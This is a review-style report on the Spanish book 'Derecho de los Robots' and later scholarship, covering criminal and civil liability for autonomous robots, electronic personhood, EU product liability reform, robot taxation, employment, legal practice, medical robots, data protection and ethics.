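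The owner may be a company. Spanish companies have been criminally liable since 2010, but only for offences that the Criminal Code lists for them. Negligent injury is not one of these, so a prosecutor in the delivery case would have to look for a blameworthy individual. That might be a manager who knew about the near misses and did nothing, but not a careful programmer whose robot later learned harmful behaviour.

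Domínguez concludes that civil and administrative rules should come before any reform of the Criminal Code and provide the basis for it. Such a reform should respect the principle of minimum intervention, under which the state uses criminal punishment only as a last resort. This order makes sense because it is difficult to convict a developer of taking an unacceptable risk before regulators have decided which risks are acceptable.

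Romeo Casabona (2022), a professor of criminal law at the University of the Basque Country, takes a similar position in *La atribución de responsabilidad penal por los hechos cometidos por sistemas autónomos*. He thinks existing criminal law can deal with the humans involved, at least in the short and medium term. Under his approach, accredited outside experts would test a risky system before it went on sale, estimate its errors and specify what it may do. The authorities would also give designers, makers, distributors and users duties of supervision. People who failed in these duties could be prosecuted if the system caused harm and they had acted intentionally or negligently.

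He accepts that legislators could make AI systems criminally liable, since they have already done so for companies. But a machine has no moral conscience and would not experience a sentence as punishment. He also fears that if lawyers stop requiring intent and blame for machines, they may begin to relax these requirements for people, who depend on them as safeguards.

Romeo Casabona would still let the judge trying the human defendants have the machine blocked, withdrawn from sale, reprogrammed or, in extreme cases, destroyed. These measures depend on the risk of another offence, not on the machine's guilt. He would extend them to every unit of the same model, because unmodified units carry the same risk. This reasoning is weaker for the delivery robot, which has changed through learning. Other units may not have learned the same habit, unless the whole fleet shares what each robot learns.

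His scheme also depends on "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, and he admits that "meaningful" is still too vague for criminal law. Barrio Andrés draws on the researcher Madeleine Elish to warn that a badly designed system can leave a human with the blame but no real chance to intervene, such as a guard who has to watch many security robots at once. A prosecutor who looked only for the person formally in control could easily pick the wrong defendant.

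### The case for an electronic person

Barrio Andrés defended electronic personality in a separate 2018 article, *Hacia una personalidad electrónica para los robots*, and returned to it in 2024. He starts from the example of companies and other organisations, which legislators treat as persons because this is useful, though nobody thinks they are alive. A company can own property, make contracts and appear in court. He thinks the most advanced robots could have a similar status, with obligations of their own and a limited set of rights, mainly over property. He rules out giving them the same rights as humans.

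Each robot would receive a unique identification when it went on the market, and a registry would record it. The robot would also carry insurance for harm to third parties. Barrio Andrés would extend electronic personhood to software that acts with some autonomy and deals with people, so an electronic person would not need a body.

Marchena sees the practical appeal of the idea, since a victim could sue the robot without first working out which human or company was responsible. But the robot could pay the injured pedestrian only from insurance or from assets that somebody had given it. Compulsory insurance with a direct claim against the insurer would give the pedestrian much the same result without creating a new legal person.

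Critics focus on the comparison with companies. Núñez Zorrilla, whom Marchena quotes at length, says that a company can bind itself only because free and conscious people run it, whereas a robot has no such person inside it. She also thinks it dangerous to give legal capacity to machines that may behave unpredictably. This dispute resembles a nineteenth-century one that Barrio Andrés describes. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny regarded legal persons as fictions that legislators create, while Otto von Gierke believed that an association of people has a real will of its own. Savigny's view would allow legislators to create an electronic person, but Gierke's gives little support for doing so.

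Another critic, Navarro Mendizábal, notes that the first asset of a robot with property rights would probably be itself, making it both owner and property. If it became insolvent, its creditors could seize the robot itself. Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla avoids some of these problems by suggesting a foundation, a form of legal person that Spanish law already has. The robot and its insurance would be the foundation's endowment, which would pay for any harm. This is ingenious, but it would protect the maker and the user from personal liability, and victims might prefer to be able to sue them.

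Barrio Andrés also compares his proposal with past changes in the legal status of people. Married women in Spain needed their husbands' consent for legal acts until 1975, and legal systems once treated slaves as things. These examples show that legal status can change, but they are of little help in deciding the status of robots, because women and slaves had interests that the law ignored, while his electronic person exists mainly to solve other people's problems with liability, trade and tax.

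In 2018 more than two hundred experts signed an open letter to the Commission against electronic personality. They argued that its supporters overestimated what robots could do and were wrong to think that nobody could prove liability for damage. They also rejected the comparison with companies, as did the Economic and Social Committee and Núñez Zorrilla.

Barrio Andrés fairly reports the majority objection to electronic personality. Most critics hold that ordinary damages law is enough if courts apply strict liability and correctly identify the people responsible, so there is no need to complicate the system. He replies that electronic personality is only one suitable tool among several, and that companies also met strong resistance before every legal system accepted them. This shows that lawyers can get used to a new kind of person, but he also needs to identify a victim who would go without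 compensation under strict liability and compulsory insurance, and he doesn't. Marchena makes the related point that if liability is purely strict, a court doesn't need to ask whether the robot was at fault, which removes most of the difficulty.

Barrio Andrés calls himself one of the few authors to defend legal personhood for robots. Marchena names two others, Ercilla García and Anguiano. Gómez-Riesco, a contributor to the book, is more cautious, and by late 2024 Barrio Andrés described it as a remote possibility for the time being.

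### EU liability law since 2018

The EU has moved away from the electronic person. Castilla Barea, in *Conclusiones del Proyecto DERPRIA*, dates the change to the Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020. In October of that year the Parliament adopted a new resolution on civil liability, in which it said that AI systems did not need legal personality. As Marchena quotes it, the Parliament saw no need to completely revise liability rules that worked well, but wanted specific adjustments. It proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, though this was again only a request to the Commission.

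The main new law is the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024), which replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared later if the cause was software or an update still under its control. Judges can order defendants to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

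Almost all of this would help the pedestrian in a claim against the manufacturer. But a delivery robot that went on the market before the change is still covered by the old rules.

Spain has to adapt its law by the same date. Its product liability rules are in a general consumer protection statute of 2007. A private claimant normally cannot enforce a directive against a company, so if Spain is late, its courts can only interpret the 2007 statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

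The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, for claims based on fault. Marchena explains that it would have let a judge order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If they refused, the judge would have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. Under certain conditions, the judge would also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The defendant could have rebutted both presumptions. Marchena still treats the proposal as pending. However, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

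The withdrawal leaves a gap in the delivery case. The new directive helps the pedestrian claim against the manufacturer and some other businesses in the supply chain, but not against a company that only uses the robot. A claim against that company still depends mostly on the Spanish Civil Code, so Gómez-Riesco's question about which existing system should cover the damage still matters in practice.

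Spanish scholars still disagree about whether robots should have legal personality. Castilla Barea's 2025 conclusions come from a publicly funded project at the University of Cádiz that compared Spanish and Italian law. Her team found that the ordinary concept of legal personality could include intelligent machines if legislators ever wanted it to, as it already includes foundations and companies, so they saw no need for a special "robot personality". The team favours strict liability with compulsory insurance for certain AI systems, especially high-risk ones, close to what Gómez-Riesco recommended in 2018. Lacruz Mantecón, who doubts that robots need their own branch of law, wrote two of the project's books.

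Ruiz Osuna (2025), in *La personalidad jurídica de los autómatas inteligentes*, by contrast, raises the possibility of a new legal category for AI, between thing and person. He discusses machines' rights to a peaceful existence and physical integrity, as well as contracts, property and family law. He would reserve the category for systems that combine strong AI, meaning a machine that really has a mind, with deep learning, autonomy and sensitivity. He accepts that machines are not yet equivalent to humans, and treats a program that can feel without having a body as a long-term hypothesis. His proposal therefore does not concern machines like the delivery robot, which could injure someone simply because it had learned a bad habit.

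## Work, tax, professional practice, data protection and ethics

Chapters VI and VII of *Derecho de los Robots* deal with the effects of replacing workers with robots. A company that replaces its warehouse workers may owe them severance pay, even though it has not injured anyone, and the state loses the social security contributions and income tax it collected on their wages. The last three chapters cover lawyers, hospitals and ethics.

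### Robots in the workplace

Esther Puente Pérez's chapter includes sections on specialisation at work and on the effect of robotics on the worker as a person. Caballero Trenado lists most of Puente Pérez's topics but not her conclusions. According to the first edition's contents pages, Puente Pérez devotes about four of her fourteen pages to social security contributions for robots, and roughly one each to accident prevention and participation.

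Sánchez-Urán Azaña and Grau Ruiz (2018) answer several of the same questions in *Robotics and Work*. They are professors of labour law and tax law at the Complutense University in Madrid, and they presented the paper a month after the book came out. They think a robot cannot be an employee, because employment is a voluntary exchange and a robot has no will. They also warn of indirect discrimination, because automating jobs held mostly by women or older people harms those groups more, even if the managers never considered sex or age.

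The two professors want legislators to specify when robots justify a dismissal on technical grounds, and to make companies try to relocate the worker first. They would also consider a quota of human employees, but only as an exceptional, temporary measure. A quota seems easy to evade, since a company could contract the work out to an automated supplier.

Spanish judges have already had to decide what counts as a technical ground for dismissal. In 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas ruled that a hotel company had unfairly dismissed an administrative employee after a program took over her tasks. The program had no body, so the case would fall outside robot law under Barrio Andrés's strict definition.

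Other problems arise when people keep their jobs and work beside machines. Sánchez-Urán Azaña and Grau Ruiz mention new psychological risks, surveillance by robots, and patent rights when a worker trains the robot. Barrio Andrés also expects robots to monitor some of the remaining staff, including professionals, and count their every action to raise productivity. A Spanish law passed in 2021, after the book appeared, gives works councils the right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

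### Social security contributions for robots

Social security contributions raised about €203 billion in Spain in 2024, or 12.8% of GDP, according to Fuenmayor (2025), in *Imposición sobre el trabajo*. They come to roughly 35% of an employee's gross wage. The employer pays almost 30 percentage points of this and the worker just over six. Robots aren't paid wages, so a company that automates a job stops paying contributions on it.

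Díaz Mordillo (2025), who works in Spain's social security administration, examines several ways to replace this money in *Estado de Bienestar 4.0*. In the most literal version, an employer would pay a contribution for each advanced robot throughout its working life. Legislators would need to base the amount on something other than wages, such as the company's output or size, and adjust it as the robot became obsolete.

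She doubts that this would work. Software also replaces workers, and programs are hard to count individually. Contributions entitle people to benefits later, whereas a robot never retires or claims unemployment pay. The authorities would also depend on companies to declare how far they had automated, and few would do so willingly if it cost them money.

Another option is to charge the company for the pensions or unemployment benefits of the people it replaced. This charge would be closer to the actual cost, but someone would have to prove that a machine, rather than a fall in sales, ended each job.

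Díaz Mordillo prefers a company levy reserved for pensions and benefits. The amount would depend on the company's economic capacity and main activity, with reductions for each person employed. She says the levy would replace ordinary contributions at companies that had restructured and cut jobs, but also that it would affect all companies equally, however modern they were. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Under the first, the levy would not apply to a new company that used robots from the start and so never had jobs to cut.

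Spain had not adopted contributions for robots when the journal accepted her article in November 2025. The Toledo Pact, the parliamentary agreement that guides Spanish pension policy, recognised in 2020 that digitalisation could reduce revenue. It recommended more varied sources of funding but did not propose a contribution for robots.

### The robot tax

Mario Segura Alastrué begins the tax chapter with the history of fears about automation, which usually starts with the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed machines between 1811 and 1816. Barrio Andrés adds that the forecasts of mass unemployment common in the 1960s proved completely unfounded, but he also cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand US workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The two points are compatible, because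 an economy can create enough jobs in the long run even if the people who lost the old ones do badly.

Segura opposes a robot tax because it would tax capital twice, and Caballero Trenado reports his view that "we" should not accept this passively. The following figures are invented for this report to illustrate his objection. A company buys a machine for €100,000 and uses it for five years. The machine earns €40,000 a year after running costs, and the company deducts €20,000 a year for depreciation. Corporate tax is 25%, Spain's general rate, and the robot tax is 5% of the purchase price.

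| Yearly amounts | Ordinary machine | Robot, tax not deductible | Robot, tax deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before taxes | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Robot tax | None | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Taxable profit | €20,000 | €20,000 | €15,000 |
| Corporate tax | €5,000 | €5,000 | €3,750 |
| Total tax | €5,000 | €10,000 | €8,750 |
| Share of profit | 25% | 50% | about 44% |

Under a robot tax, the state taxes both the robot and the profit it produces. A company pays half as much tax, or slightly more than half, on an ordinary machine that earns the same profit, so it has a reason to avoid anything the tax office might call a robot.

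This is a fair point about distortion, but double taxation alone is not a sufficient objection. Contributions on a €30,000 salary already come to about €10,500, and the worker then pays income tax on the salary. Shareholders likewise pay tax on dividends from profits the company has already paid tax on. Segura would need to show that the combined burden on robots is too high, or that it falls on the wrong investments.

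Fuenmayor, who teaches economics at the University of Valencia, supports a robot tax. He starts from Bill Gates's 2017 argument that a robot doing a person's job should generate the same tax as that person did. He also thinks that present taxes encourage too much automation, and cites Acemoglu's figures for the United States, where the effective rate is about 25.5% on labour and 5% on capital. At first, he would probably tax the ownership of robots. If robots later became legal persons, they could pay something like corporate tax or social security contributions themselves. *El robot como contribuyente* (2021) also considers robots as taxpayers, along with a separate robot tax and changes to tax deductions.

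Gates's principle would be expensive to apply in full. If the robot in the example replaced the €30,000 employee, a non-deductible levy equal to the lost contributions would cost €10,500 a year. With corporate tax, the state would take €15,500 of the €20,000 profit, before replacing the worker's income tax. Many companies would then keep the worker or move production abroad. Some supporters want the first outcome, but presumably not the second.

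Izagirre Aranguren (2022), in *Retos que plantean los robots en el Derecho Financiero*, looks for alternatives to a robot tax because she expects one to harm innovation. If tax breaks cause too much automation, a simpler remedy is to reduce them. South Korea did this in 2017 by cutting a tax credit for investment in automation. Such a cut would largely avoid Segura's objection, since it removes a subsidy without adding a second tax.

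Barrio Andrés also discusses these incentives. He wrongly states that companies can deduct the cost of machines but not wages; Spanish companies can deduct both. The advantage of machines comes from faster depreciation, special credits and the absence of social security contributions.

The EU has not adopted a robot tax. Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament who drafted the 2017 resolution, suggested studying one, but the adopted text left her suggestion out (Ossandón Cerda, 2020, *Taxation on robots?*). Barrio Andrés says the idea has failed so far because people fear it would harm innovation and because it is hard to measure how many jobs a given machine has displaced. Spain had no robot tax in late 2025, when Díaz Mordillo wrote, and she treats one only as a possible reform.

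### Universal basic income

Segura gives about six pages to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or wealth, and only three to the robot tax. Sánchez-Urán Azaña and Grau Ruiz cite him on Switzerland, where voters rejected a basic income partly because of its cost. They also cite his remark that politicians find it easier to put a robot tax in an election programme than more spending on research and education.

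Fuenmayor would use the robot tax to pay for a basic income, but a tax on robots alone could fund very little of it. Paying €600 a month to each of Spain's roughly 49 million residents would cost about €353 billion a year, more than the roughly €333 billion that social security contributions and income tax together raised in 2024. A levy of €5,000 on each of 50,000 robots would raise €250 million, less than a thousandth of the cost. Savings on other benefits would reduce the cost, and a broader tax on automation would raise more.

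Sánchez-Urán Azaña and Grau Ruiz expect limited budgets to force governments towards a conditional income, limited by age, amount or duration. They report that support for a basic income in Finland fell from 70% to 35% when people heard that taxes would rise to pay for it. In 2020, Spain introduced a conditional minimum income for poor households.

### Legal practice

Darío López Rincón's chapter covers AI tools for lawyers and the systems of the large American technology companies. According to Caballero Trenado's summary, López Rincón concludes that law is the hardest profession to replace. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne partly supports this. They estimated the probability of automation at 3.5% for US lawyers, which was low but not the lowest, and at 94% for paralegals and legal assistants.

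Later tests suggest that López Rincón was too confident about the work itself. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared several legal AI products with lawyers. The best products did better than the lawyers at answering questions about documents and summarising them, but the lawyers were better at marking up changes to contracts. In a randomised trial that Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published the same year, law students with AI tools produced better work and finished most tasks faster, though one of the two tools introduced some invented material. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the results probably understate what AI can do in a law office in late 2026.

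Lawyers may keep their profession even if they lose many of its tasks to automation. Spanish courts require a qualified lawyer in most proceedings, and that lawyer is responsible for the contents of the client's documents. In 2024 the Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer who had submitted nineteen invented quotations from its judgments, and rejected his explanation about a faulty database. The requirement for a qualified lawyer protects the jobs of those who sign documents, but it does much less for junior staff who research cases and summarise documents, and firms could well need fewer of them.

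### Health care

Roberto García Portero divides medical robots into prosthetic and rehabilitation robots, care robots, and surgical robots. He concentrates on surgical robots, covering their history, their main uses and their role in operations, which matters for liability. In the most common surgical systems, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console, so these systems would fail Barrio Andrés's strict sense-think-act test, although the book treats them as one of its main examples.

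García Portero asks for new legislation with its own liability rules and "control of the mathematical algorithms of robots and of their big data". The case for special liability rules is weaker when a surgeon directs each movement, because a court can apply the usual standard of professional care if the surgeon cuts in the wrong place, and the patient can claim against the manufacturer if a robotic arm jams. The case is stronger when the robot chooses where to cut, because the surgeon may be unable to predict or correct the choice in time.

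Legislators have done more to meet his request for control of algorithms. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, passed in 2017 and in effect since 2021, covers software as well as equipment and requires independent assessment of riskier devices. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. Neither law creates the special liability regime he wanted, so injured patients still rely on general rules and the revised law on defective products.

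### Data protection

None of the ten chapters is about data protection. The contents pages list only two sections on it, one of at most two pages in the chapter on lawyers and another on page 224 in the health chapter. This is very little for a book published in March 2018. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had been public since 2016 and began to apply across the EU that May. The second edition probably still had no chapter on the subject, since the only chapter it added was on general principles.

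In 2024, Barrio Andrés warned that cleaning robots record information about their surroundings and share it with a company, and that voice-controlled devices may give outsiders access to conversations. Lawyers and doctors also keep records, but their clients expect this, and they have duties of confidentiality. He also worried that a company could exploit people's trust in a robot by using a child's attachment to it to sell upgrades, slipping advertising into ordinary conversation, or having the robot ask questions that draw out personal details.

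The GDPR covers much of this but leaves difficult questions. It exempts purely household activities, so a family can usually film its own living room, but a manufacturer that collects the recordings is not exempt. The manufacturer needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must build data protection into the design. The owner's consent does not obviously cover a visiting friend. In Spain, children can generally consent for themselves from the age of 14, which may be too young to resist a robot they regard as a companion.

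Compensation is also a problem. Barrio Andrés cites a December 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about a German municipality that had published personal data online. The court held that even slight distress can justify compensation, but the claimant has to prove it. Someone whose vacuum cleaner has sent a map of the house to a company may find it difficult to show any damage. A chapter on robots in the home could have combined these questions with the book's work on liability.

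### Ethics

Ángel Manuel Sánchez García starts the final chapter with myths, literature and film, and then spends about ten pages on the culture in which science develops. He also discusses transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the body and mind. Both reviewers quote his statement that intelligence, whether natural or artificial, is neither good nor bad in itself, and that what matters is how it is used.

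He is pessimistic about how people will use it because he thinks few of them cultivate ethics. He believes people no longer want Prometheus to bring fire from the gods. They are more conscious of human imperfection and destructiveness, so they turn to Dionysus, the Greek god of wine. He therefore argues that faith in science should give way to judgment, with the choice between "either we with the machines, or the machines with us" made in each concrete situation.

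This would give designers limited help, because much of a robot's effect depends on choices they make before anyone uses it. A toy that questions children about their parents is objectionable even if the family uses it as intended. The instruction to judge each situation suits a doctor deciding whether to operate with a robot, but a manufacturer has to write software for thousands of situations in advance.

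Barrio Andrés describes this difficulty when he discusses driverless cars. The Moral Machine website asked millions of people whom a car should save in an unavoidable accident. Critics replied that the site confused one person's choice with a general policy. A driver who swerves towards an elderly pedestrian makes one terrible decision, but a programmer who gives younger pedestrians priority decides against older ones in every such accident.

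Legislators also have to write general rules. González Estévez links the chapter to a need for ethical codes that would keep machines under human control and direct them towards happiness and justice. These aims are too broad to settle a dispute over two designs. A German government commission had already produced a more usable code for automated driving in June 2017. It prohibits cars from choosing between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition, a rule that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check.
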